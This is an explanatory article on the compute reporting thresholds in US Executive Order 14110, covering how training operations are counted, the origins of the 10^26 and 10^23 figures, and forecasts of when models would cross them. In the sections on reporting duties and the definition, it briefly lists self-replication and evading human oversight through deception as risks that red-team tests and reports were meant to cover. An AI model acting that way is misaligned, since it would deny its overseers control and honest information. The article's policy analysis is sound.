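# The reporting thresholds of US Executive Order 14110 and when AI models crossed them

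## What the order required and how computing power is measured

US President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of ...", on 30 October 2023. It covered safety standards, civil rights and the hiring of AI specialists, among other subjects. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (2024), the order gave over 100 tasks to more than 50 federal bodies.

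Section 4.2 of the order required companies building the largest AI models, and anyone holding a very large computing cluster, to report to the federal government. Three thresholds for computing power determined which models and clusters were covered. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government compel companies to supply information. The requirements ended when President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

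### Who had to report, and what

The text of section 4.2, in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to impose two reporting duties. One fell on companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" what the order calls potential dual-use foundation models. Such a company had to keep the government informed about:

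- any training under way or planned, including the physical and cyber defences that protected the training process against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and who held the model's weights (the numbers that a model learns in training, which anyone who copies them can use to run it), and how the company guarded them;
- how the model did in red-team tests, in which testers play the attacker and try to bring out harmful behaviour, and what the company had done in response.

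The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any red-team testing they had done on four subjects: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and the possibility of a model copying or spreading itself.

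The other duty concerned hardware and applied to more than companies. Any company, individual or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" had to report its existence, location and total computing power. This difference in wording may have mattered less than it seems. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that ran the reporting, published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) that defined "company" to include non-profit bodies, universities and research centres.

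The order required companies to report to the government, but not to get its approval. A company could go ahead with a planned training run after disclosing it, and could release a model even after reporting bad test results. Section 4.2 did not make release conditional on testing or sharing results, and its interim wording on tests covered only those a company had chosen to run. Reporting against NIST's guidance would have come closer to a duty to test, but models still would not have had to meet a passing standard. Some coverage overstated the requirements. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, for example, wrote in the week of the signing that companies had to perform safety tests and share the results before releasing a model more widely.

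The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Reactions to the Executive Order*, called the duties "very mild reporting requirements" that fell on only a few giant corporations. But the Congressional Research Service's *The AI Executive Order and Its Potential Implications for DOD* (2023) cites the analyst Michael T. Klare's argument that unsatisfactory red-team results might deter big institutional customers, including the Defense Department.

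### What a dual-use foundation model is

The order's definition has five parts, and a model has to meet all of them. The model

1. is trained on broad data;
2. generally uses self-supervision, meaning that it learns from raw data (by predicting the next word of a text, for example) and not from examples that people have labelled;
3. contains at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it;
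4. is applicable across a wide range of contexts;
5. performs at a high level, or could do so after easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

The order gives three examples for the last part of the definition: making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically; and evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation. A model still meets the definition even if the version customers use has technical safeguards meant to block these abilities.

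A company could not easily apply this test on its own, because the fifth part depends on what a model can do. Nobody knows that with much confidence before training, but the duty to report began at the planning stage. Computing power is easier to use because a developer has to budget for it in advance. Section 4.2(b) therefore required Commerce to define "technical conditions" for the models and clusters subject to the reporting duties, and set three thresholds to apply until it did.

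| Threshold | What it applied to | Where the line lay |
|---|---|---|
| General threshold | Any AI model | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations used in training |
| Biological threshold | A model trained using primarily biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences | More than 10^23 integer or floating-point operations used in training |
| Cluster threshold | Machines in a single data center, joined by networking of over 100 Gbit/s | A theoretical maximum of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI |

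The definition and the thresholds in the table do not match exactly. The interim clause covers "any model" above the threshold and does not repeat the definition's five-part test. BIS read the two together in its 2024 proposal, which describes the duties as intended for dual-use foundation models that also meet the technical conditions. The difference hardly matters for a general-purpose language model, since one that takes 10^26 operations to train will almost certainly have tens of billions of parameters, but it could matter for a specialised model.

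Commerce was to set its own technical conditions, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and then update them regularly. The order's three numbers applied only "until such technical conditions are defined". Almost a year later, BIS was still asking for public comment on what the conditions should be, and its proposal kept both 10^26 and 10^20.

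### Operations and operations per second

Two of the thresholds measure an amount of computation, and the third measures speed. The unit of computation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. Computers store such a number as a whole number and a scale, just as 6.25 can be written as 625 × 10^-2, and the point "floats" because the scale can change. The order also counts integer operations, which use only whole numbers, so a developer could not escape the thresholds by switching to whole-number arithmetic.

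FLOP per second is a rate that describes the speed of a chip or a cluster. The abbreviations are easy to confuse because writers use "FLOPs" for the plural of FLOP and "FLOPS" for FLOP per second. Multiplying the rate by time gives the number of FLOP, just as multiplying speed by time gives distance. According to *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide to compute accounting, an H100 (the Nvidia chip behind many of the large models of 2024) is rated at 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second and can do at most about 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. At that rate, a single H100 would need about 28 million hours, or about 3,200 years, to do 10^26 FLOP.

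A cluster at the reporting threshold of 10^20 FLOP per second could train a model at the general threshold of 10^26 FLOP in roughly a month. At its theoretical maximum, the cluster would finish in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. No real cluster sustains that speed, and at 40% of it, training would take about 29 days.

A chip's rated speed also depends on how many bits it uses for each number. NVIDIA lists the H100's peak speed as 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 × 10^12 with 8-bit numbers. Data Center Dynamics pointed out at the time that the order does not specify a format, and thought 16-bit was most likely because AI companies usually quote 16-bit speeds.

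### Estimating the compute of a training run

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* limits this to the final version of the system, excluding abandoned attempts and small trial runs. Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps a large public database of AI models, and much of what outsiders know about which models crossed the thresholds comes from its estimates. There are two standard ways to estimate training compute.

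One way is to count the operations. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When it processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so this forward pass costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training then needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust every parameter to make the prediction better, and that costs about twice as much again, or 4 FLOP per parameter. Together they come to 6:

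training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the developer runs through the same data more than once, each pass counts.

The other way starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × training time

Utilisation is the share of their theoretical peak performance that chips deliver in practice. They lose the rest waiting for data from memory or from each other. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, who set out both formulas, were unsure what figure to assume but recommended 30% for large language models. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its database, now gives a typical range of 30 to 50% for large training runs. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information, because the hardware method usually requires guessing the utilisation.

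Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a good model to try this on, because Meta published nearly everything the formulas need. The company's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. So:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same figure, as does Epoch AI. Epoch AI's figure adds little confirmation because it was also calculated from the parameter count and the size of the dataset.

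Hardware use gives a better estimate of training compute. Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, a model card that covers the whole Llama 3.1 family, lists 30.84 million H100-hours of training for the 405B model. At peak 16-bit speed, that would be 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Meta measured utilisation of 38 to 43%, which lowers the estimate to between 4.2 and 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, or 10 to 25% above the count from parameters and tokens.

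Part of the gap arises because the factor of 6 leaves out the computation a model does to compare the tokens of a passage with one another, which grows with the length of the passage. NVIDIA's layer-by-layer count for the same model includes this computation and comes to about 2.65 × 10^12 FLOP per token, compared with 2.43 × 10^12 using the factor of 6. Over 15.6 trillion tokens, NVIDIA's figure gives a total of 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The rest of the gap may be chip time lost to interruptions or used for later training stages, but Meta does not break down the hours.

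All of these figures are less than half the general reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or 38% of the threshold. Meta would have needed about 2.6 times as much compute to reach it, either by training the same model on 41 trillion tokens or by training a model of a little over a trillion parameters on the same data. A run of 10^26 FLOP would have taken about six months without a break on the roughly 16,000 chips Meta used, at the speed it reported.

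Older models used much less computing power. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP for the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and 2.5 × 10^24 for Google's PaLM. PaLM therefore used a fortieth of the general threshold. GPT-3 used less than a three-hundredth, but still about three times the threshold for biological models.

Many newer models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. The counting formula should include only those active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies this rule to Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion for each token. With 17 trillion training tokens, its training compute comes to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would give about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly 30 times too much.

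A developer can get its training compute from its own records, but outsiders often can't determine it because many leading companies publish neither parameter counts nor chip-hours. In such cases, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's compute by comparing its scores on standard tests with those of models whose compute it knows. When Epoch tried this on models with known figures, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch labels the entries in its database by how uncertain they are. A "confident" entry should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one within a factor of about 31. Errors of this size may not matter for a model far below the threshold. But if an estimate of 5 × 10^25 FLOP could be off by a factor of 3, the true figure could be anywhere from 1.7 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26, so the model could be on either side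 of the general threshold.

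## What counts toward the 10^26-operation threshold

The general threshold covers "any model that was trained using" more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The order defines both kinds of operation but does not define training, so it leaves open whether a developer should count fine-tuning, failed runs or the computing power used to produce training data.

Even the definitions of the operations are loose. They cover "any mathematical operation or assignment", and an assignment stores a value. Read literally, the order would count every time a chip copies a number. The standard formula for training compute counts only multiplications and additions.

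BIS tried to be more exact in a rule it proposed in the Federal Register (2024) but never finalized. A company would have had to notify BIS if it conducted, or planned to conduct within six months, "any AI model training run" of more than 10^26 operations. BIS defined a training run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". Its examples came from both pre-training, the first large run on general data, and fine-tuning. They included reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its further training.

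The order's threshold applies to the operations used to train a model, while the proposal's applies to those in a single training run. Most of the hard cases below depend on this difference.

BIS's proposal counted the most common step in training, the multiply-accumulate, as two operations. This step multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). Some software counts it as one operation because chips usually perform it with a single instruction, but Epoch AI points out that manufacturers' peak speeds usually assume two. The factor of 6 in the standard formula is also based on two. Counting it as one would halve every total, reducing Llama 3.1 405B's from 3.8 × 10^25 to 1.9 × 10^25, and a developer could do twice as much training before having to report. The order arguably implied a count of two as well, since a multiplication and an addition are two mathematical operations.

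### Post-training

Suppose a company trains a base model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then spends 3 × 10^25 on post-training. Neither stage reaches the threshold alone, but together they total 1.1 × 10^26. The order's wording favours adding the two together, because the finished model was trained using both.

The proposal is less clear. It plainly treats post-training as training, but the company could argue that it conducted two runs, each below 10^26. BIS could reply that both stages belong to a single process by which the model learns. BIS's reading would make more sense, since otherwise a company could avoid reporting by splitting its training into stages, but the text does not rule out the company's reading. CCIA, a trade association for computer and internet companies, complained to BIS about the "lack of clarity" in the definition and asked for a list of activities that companies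 would not have to report (CCIA, 2024).

Post-training can also take a model over the threshold late in its development, even if the developer had not planned to cross it. MIRI, a research non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, asked BIS to require prompt notice of an unplanned run above the threshold, for example within one business week (MIRI, 2024).

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the US figure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) answer the question of stages by treating everything a provider does to a model after the start of the large pre-training run as development of the same model. Under that approach, the example clearly comes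 to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

If a second company does the post-training, the finished model still took 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train, but the order does not specify whether the second company must count the first company's operations. Under the proposal, neither company has conducted a run above 10^26 operations, so probably neither has to notify BIS.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes responsible for the modified model if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The company in the example uses 37.5%, so it would be responsible. If it used 2.5 × 10^25 operations, or about 31%, it would not be. The Commission chose a ratio because training on a given amount of data takes more compute when the model is larger.

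BIS adopted something similar in January 2025, in an export rule that restricted the weights of closed models trained on more than 10^26 operations. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule could also reach a closed model built on an open one, but only if the additional training used at least 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the training operations, whichever was higher. The rule would have covered the example if the base model were open. The government dropped the rule later that year.

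### Several versions of one model

Developers often turn one base model into several products. If a base model is trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and ten fine-tuned versions each add 10^24, each version is a model "trained using" more than 10^26 operations, so the order, taken literally, covers all ten. It would also cover a version that a university laboratory made from published weights in a few days. The proposal avoids this because only the base run exceeds 10^26 operations and only the company that conducted it has to notify BIS.

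If the base model had used 9.5 × 10^25 operations instead, the developer would have used 1.05 × 10^26 operations for training in total. But each version would have taken only 9.6 × 10^25, including the base model's training, and neither US text requires adding separate versions together.

The Frontier Model Forum is a body formed by major AI companies. Its *Measuring Training Compute* recommends that a developer report only the best version of each base model in a fixed period, such as six months, because assessing every version would be burdensome and provide little extra information. However, the version with the best overall scores may not be the most dangerous one. A version tuned for biology or hacking could do worse on general tests and still matter more to a government worried about weapons. MIRI asked BIS to collect details of this kind of specialised fine-tuning.

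Developers can also merge the weights of separately trained models. Merging two models trained with 6 × 10^25 operations each would produce a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations behind it, although neither training run reached the threshold. The European Commission counts the compute used to train both. The Forum does so if the developer then trains the merged model further. The order's wording also suggests counting both, but the proposal's reference to a training run suggests counting each run separately.

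### A small model trained on a larger model's outputs

In distillation, a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". The student may train on text the teacher wrote, or learn to copy the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* lists distillation among the uses of compute that existing measures miss, and notes that a strong teacher can give a student more capability per operation of the student's own training.

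The number of operations missed can be very large. Suppose a teacher model with 1 trillion parameters, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, generates 10 trillion tokens of text, and a student model with 70 billion parameters trains on all of it. Generating each token takes one forward pass through the teacher, or about 2 operations per parameter.

| What the developer counts | Operations | Running total |
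|---|---|---|
| Training the student (6 × 70 billion × 10 trillion) | 4.2 × 10^24 | 4.2 × 10^24 |
| Generating the text (2 × 1 trillion × 10 trillion) | 2 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| Training the teacher | 2 × 10^26 | 2.2 × 10^26 |

The student is over the threshold only if the developer includes the teacher's own training. In ordinary English, the order does not seem to require this, because the computing power used to train the teacher was not used to train the student. The proposal probably also excludes operations used to generate text, because a model is not learning from data while it writes. The answer is less clear when the teacher runs alongside the student and supplies probabilities during training. Those operations take place within the student's training run, so a literal reader might include them.

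Later rule-makers disagreed about how to count distillation. If more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the January 2025 export rule counted the operations used to generate that data. It also counted the operations used to train the other model if that model's weights were unpublished. Under this rule, the student model's total would be 2.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above the threshold.

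Six months later, the Commission chose the middle figure. Its guidelines count the compute used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, but not the compute used to train the teacher. The student's total would be 2.4 × 10^25 operations, far below the US threshold but above the EU's 10^25, whereas counting only the student's own training would have put it below both.

If a distilled model's count leaves out the operations used to train its teacher, a developer can keep a capable model below a threshold by training it on a larger model's outputs. Including those operations, however, could subject a modest student model to the same requirements as its teacher, even if it gained only a small part of the teacher's abilities. Whether this is reasonable depends on how much capability distillation transfers, which an operation count cannot measure.

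### Failed runs and wasted computation

A company that abandons a model after 1.3 × 10^26 operations has still conducted a training run above the threshold. Neither the order nor the proposal makes reporting depend on release. Both also cover planned training runs, so a company that intended to use 1.3 × 10^26 operations and stopped at 6 × 10^25 may already have had to report.

It is less clear how to count failed attempts. If a company abandons one attempt at 4 × 10^25 operations, starts again from scratch and finishes at 8 × 10^25, the project has used 1.2 × 10^26 operations, but training the successful model took only 8 × 10^25. Both US texts point to the smaller figure because the attempts were separate runs that produced separate models.

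But sometimes a developer returns to a saved copy from earlier in the same run and discards the training done after it. If 9.5 × 10^25 operations led to the final weights and another 10^25 were discarded, the run used 1.05 × 10^26 operations, so the proposal's wording seems to cover it. The order's wording could be read as either including or excluding the discarded operations.

To save memory, a developer can delete intermediate results during training and recalculate them when the backward pass needs them. Recalculating everything takes roughly one extra forward pass, which raises the total from 6 to 8 operations per parameter per token. A training run counted as 8 × 10^25 operations under the standard formula would actually use about 1.07 × 10^26. Neither US text specifies which figure to use. Another part of section 4.2, on foreign customers of US cloud companies, refers to a model that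 "requires" more than 10^26 operations. That wording would better support excluding unnecessary operations.

The Frontier Model Forum excludes both discarded branches and recomputation because neither adds to the final model. CCIA urged BIS to draw on the Forum's principles. The Commission also excludes recomputation, along with compute used for exploratory research and other work that improves a model only through what people learn from it.

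The Commission is stricter about synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100, because it needed them to find the ten. Much the same reasoning could apply to failed experiments that helped a developer find the right settings. The Commission's distinction between the two is defensible, but applying it takes some judgement.

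*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) instead recommends counting all the compute a project uses. This would make it harder for a developer to lower its total by relabelling part of the work as an experiment, and an auditor could check more of the total against records of chip use. However, the narrower count seems better suited to a threshold meant to indicate what a model can do, since wasted compute does not make a model more capable.

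### Number formats and margins of error

Training in 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic does not lower the count. The order's definition of a floating-point operation sets no minimum number of bits, so an operation on two 8-bit numbers counts the same as one on two 16-bit numbers. The Frontier Model Forum and the Commission both adopt this rule explicitly.

Lower-precision arithmetic makes the threshold faster to reach. If 16,000 H100 chips would take six months to perform 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, they would take three months in 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation. The same number of chips that doubled their speed again with 4-bit arithmetic would take about six and a half weeks. The Forum acknowledges that the workload differs, but considers the number of operations the main driver of capability.

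Neither US text gives a margin of error. The Forum would accept approximations that change the total by less than 5%. The Commission asks for a best estimate accurate to within 30%. That margin suits estimates made before training has finished, but it can leave unclear whether a model near a threshold has crossed it. If the estimate is 1.1 × 10^26, the true total could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.4 × 10^26.

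### When a model meets only one of the two tests

Even an exact operation count would not fully settle who had to report. A model could exceed the threshold without having the tens of billions of parameters or the dangerous abilities that define a dual-use foundation model, or it could meet that definition with fewer operations.

The parameter requirement is unlikely to exclude language models that reach 10^26 operations. A model with 10 billion parameters would have to train on about 1,700 trillion tokens to get there, more than 100 times as many as Llama 3.1 405B. The requirement could exclude biological models, which have a lower compute threshold. The requirement of serious risk is more of a problem, because a company might train a video generator with 2 × 10^26 operations and argue that it has no dangerous abilities.

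The best argument that the company must report anyway is that the interim clause covers "any model", and that the duty applies to companies developing "potential" dual-use foundation models. On this reading, the government uses the operation count to identify potentially dangerous models before anyone can test them. The company could answer that it must supply information only about dual-use foundation models, and that it has no such models. The order does not resolve this, but the first reading seems stronger. If developers could exempt themselves by judging their own models safe, the government would not hear about the models they misjudged.

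The BIS proposal contains both readings. Its introduction describes the duties as applying to dual-use foundation models, but the proposed regulation itself requires notice of any AI training run above 10^26 operations, whatever the model is for. After receiving a notice, BIS would send questions, and the main topics listed concern dual-use foundation models. The video company would therefore have had to notify BIS but might have had little to tell it afterwards, although BIS reserved the right to ask about other topics.

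The answer is clearer in the reverse case, where a model meets the definition but uses fewer than 10^26 operations. The developer had no duty to report such a model, however dangerous it was, because under the order the technical conditions determine which models are subject to reporting. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024), a law firm's summary, likewise describes the threshold as determining which models would be subject to the requirements.

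The EU handles both mismatches by using its operation count only as a presumption about a model's capabilities. A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission, but may present evidence that the model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models. The provider must prove its case, and its obligations continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Under the order, Commerce could have covered such a model only by changing the technical conditions for reporting.

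## Where the numbers came from and what officials expected them to catch

The US government does not seem to have published its reasons for choosing 10^26 or 10^23. Neither the order nor BIS's 2024 proposal in the Federal Register explains the numbers, and the proposal left biological models to a separate survey. However, researchers had publicly suggested 10^26 before the order, and officials described roughly which models they expected that threshold to catch. The origin of 10^23 is much harder to trace.

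Officials had no earlier regulation to copy. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* calls the order the "first living example" of a compute threshold.

### Earlier proposals

The order's basic approach resembles one that Jason Matheny proposed to the Senate six months earlier. Matheny is the president of RAND, a non-profit research organisation that does a lot of work for the US government, and he previously worked in the White House. In March, his *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023) suggested that the government consider tracking where powerful computing hardware went and what people used it for, but it gave no numbers. In April, his *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) recommended using the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and models. His examples were more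 than 1,000 AI chips, 10^27 "bit operations" and 100 billion parameters.

Matheny did not define bit operations, which are a different unit from FLOP. If he meant the number of operations multiplied by the number of bits in each number, 10^27 bit operations would be about 6 × 10^25 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, or 1.25 × 10^26 in 8-bit arithmetic. Both figures are close to the order's general threshold, but the conversion is a guess.

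The figure of 10^26 FLOP appears in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues. They discussed how a regulator could identify potentially dangerous models before anyone had trained them, but wrote that they did not have "a definite recommendation". One option was to presume that any foundation model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, for example 10^26 FLOP, might be dangerous. They also suggested exempting models below "(say) 1E26 FLOP", so that academics and small developers could be sure the rules did not apply to them.

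The paper mentioned 10^26 but did not show that danger begins there. Anderljung and colleagues thought that no broadly capable model yet seemed dangerous enough to need this kind of regulation, which is a reason to set the threshold above existing models. They also saw an advantage in a threshold that only rich developers could reach, because those developers could afford to comply. They estimated that 10^26 FLOP would cost close to $100 million or more in computing alone. This seems about right, since a run of that size at 40% utilisation would take about 70 million H100-hours, which would cost $140 million at an assumed $2 an hour.

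The order did not adopt two of their other ideas. One was a threshold that would fall by a formula as better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute. The other was minimal requirements for releasing the weights of models one or two orders of magnitude below the threshold, since someone else could train such a model further and push it past the threshold.

The closest match to the order came in September 2023, six weeks before Biden signed it. Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND and, like Matheny, a former White House official, told a Senate subcommittee that security requirements could apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which he described as "several times larger than any AI system made before" (*Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott 2023). His description fits Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading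 model at the time, was trained with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, because the threshold was 4.8 times as high.

Alstott's example for clusters was more than 10,000 advanced AI chips. If those were H100s, their combined peak speed would be about 10^19 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a tenth of the order's cluster threshold. So officials did not take the cluster threshold from his testimony, even if they took the model threshold from it.

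Other researchers preferred a lower threshold. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), published the same month as the order, proposed that cloud companies check the identity of customers who buy very large amounts of computing power. It suggested an initial threshold at the compute used for models like GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 2. Based on the estimate for GPT-4, that would be about a fifth of the order's threshold, and it would have covered models already on the market.

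### RAND's part in drafting the order

RAND also helped to write the order, although accounts differ on how much. In September 2024 Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), wrote to Matheny to ask about it. He cited a December 2023 Politico article reporting that a senior information scientist (the title Alstott used in his testimony) and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4, which contains the reporting duties. According to Cruz, Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed the order, but a RAND spokesperson later described that help as initial recommendations for some provisions.

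Cruz strongly opposed the order, and in the same letter he accused RAND of helping the administration censor Americans, so his claims about motives deserve caution. He also overstated the overlap between the order and Alstott's testimony when he wrote that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations. Alstott wanted an independent assessment of each frontier model, with the possibility of holding back an unsafe one, but the order only required developers to report.

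RAND is probably the most likely route by which 10^26 reached the order, given its work on section 4 and Alstott's testimony, but this evidence is circumstantial. Anderljung and colleagues had published the same number two months before Alstott spoke, and no public document shows who in the government chose it or what alternatives they considered.

There is even less evidence about 10^23. The figure does not appear in the RAND testimony or in *Frontier AI Regulation*. Alstott told senators that AI could eventually allow one person to cause a pandemic, but his specific proposals on biology concerned the synthesis of genetic material. He wanted suppliers to check their customers' identities and to screen DNA above a certain length, such as 50 base pairs, for signs of a pathogen. He did not propose a lower compute threshold for biological models. Officials presumably thought that a model trained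 on DNA or protein sequences could be dangerous at a much smaller scale than a general model, but they did not explain why the threshold should be a thousand times lower.

### What officials said in 2023

The closest thing to an official rationale comes from anonymous remarks to reporters and policy experts. According to CIO Dive, a senior administration official told reporters that the threshold, as the official understood it, would "not catch any system currently on the market". The official said the measure was mainly meant for the next generation of models, and that the White House had not considered restricting systems already available to the public.

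Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, heard much the same at a virtual briefing before the order's release. He told Henshall (2023), in *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*, that an official said the threshold would miss current models but probably catch the next generation of state-of-the-art ones. The two accounts may describe the same briefing or even the same official, so they may not be fully independent.

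Both statements concern the general threshold. At least one biological model had already passed the separate line of 10^23.

Both officials, as reported, described where the threshold stood in relation to existing models, and neither said that models become dangerous at 10^26 operations. This may have been deliberate, because nobody had a good way to decide which models were dangerous enough to cover. Scharre told Henshall that experts did not know how to define such models, and called computing power a "crude proxy" for what a model can do. With a threshold just above the best existing models, the government could start collecting information without first judging whether GPT-4 was dangerous.

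### When the trend would have reached the threshold

The officials did not say when they expected the next generation to arrive, but Henshall's article contains enough to work out a rough date. It reported that the compute used to train AI models had doubled every six months for the past decade, according to Epoch AI, and that GPT-4 was about a factor of five below the threshold. Using the more exact estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP:

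10^26 ÷ (2.1 × 10^25) ≈ 4.8

log2(4.8) ≈ 2.25 doublings

2.25 × 6 months ≈ 13.5 months

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so a leading model on this trend would have crossed the threshold around the end of April 2024, six months after the order.

The result depends heavily on the GPT-4 estimate used as the starting point, and OpenAI has not published the true figure. The doubling time matters less. Scharre's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (CNAS, 2024) found a slightly slower doubling time of seven months for the largest models, which moves the crossing to July 2024.

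| Assumed compute of GPT-4 | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 6 months | 2.25 | Late April 2024 |
| 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 7 months | 2.25 | July 2024 |
| 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP (three times as high) | 6 months | 0.67 | July 2023 |
| 7 × 10^24 FLOP (a third as high) | 6 months | 3.84 | February 2025 |

Officials may have chosen 10^26 because, by the same arithmetic, it was the only power of ten that would exclude existing models but cover the next generation. A threshold of 10^25 would have covered GPT-4, and 10^27 was 48 times GPT-4's compute, a level the six-month trend would not have reached until the end of 2025.

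A smooth trend is only a rough guide because each company increases its compute in large jumps. GPT-4 used about 67 times as much compute as GPT-3, which came out almost three years earlier. Another jump of that size would have taken OpenAI to about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, far above the threshold. The officials' expectation about the next generation was therefore quite likely to be right if they meant OpenAI's next full generation, but that generation could easily have arrived a year or two after April 2024.

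Companies could also have chosen to stay below the threshold. Divyansh Kaushik, of the Federation of American Scientists, told Henshall that it might encourage them to get similar performance from less compute, particularly if reporting put their trade secrets at risk. The incentive was probably weak for most companies, since reporting cost very little compared with a training run of around $100 million.

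The government should have learned of a threshold crossing well before the public did, because the duty to report covered training that was planned or under way. A company releasing a model in late April 2024 would probably have been training it by 28 January, Commerce's deadline for imposing the duty. CNAS notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in November 2023 that the company was working on GPT-5.

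### Forecasts made at the time

Published forecasts were mostly later or vaguer than this extrapolation. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, wrote that no company had deployed a model large enough to meet the threshold and that none was likely to "for a year or more". It also put the threshold at roughly 100 times GPT-4's training compute, compared with Epoch AI's factor of 4.8. If the factor had been 100, compute doubling every six months would not have reached the threshold until July 2026.

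Samuel Hammond, an economist at the foundation, said in his reaction to the order that the threshold might not apply to any model until after 2025. He based this on a forecast from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions.

Forecasters were more confident about a later question on the same site, Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024), which asked whether the government would find, before 2026, that someone had trained a model with at least 10^26 FLOP. The question opened in February 2024, and its 32 forecasters put the probability at 90%. A yes required a company to cross the threshold and the government to recognise it, so they must have thought a crossing by the end of 2025 at least 90% likely. Their forecast does not show whether they expected the crossing in spring 2024 or much later. Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January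 2025, the day Trump revoked the order.

CNAS projected in March 2024 that by the late 2020s or early 2030s, developers could be training models with about 1,000 times GPT-4's compute, or around 2 × 10^28 FLOP. That would be 200 times the general threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Under this projection, only the leading models would exceed the threshold at first, but large developers would soon use that much compute routinely.

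By the end of April 2024, there was no general agreement that anyone had crossed the US threshold. In May, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, placed current frontier models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations and described the range from 10^26 to 10^27 as above the frontier. Their classification still put the US threshold at the very top of what developers had done, and the EU's threshold of 10^25 at the start of the frontier.

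### BIS's estimate of September 2024

BIS took a similar view in its proposed rule, published in the Federal Register on 11 September 2024. It wrote that the threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use". Its public source for this was a survey of large models that Epoch AI had published five months earlier, in April. The phrase "in use" leaves out models that companies were still training.

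BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and described all of them as well-resourced technology companies. The range is too wide to be very informative, since it runs from no companies at all to a number that could include most of the large US developers and cloud companies. BIS did not separate companies with large models from those with large clusters.

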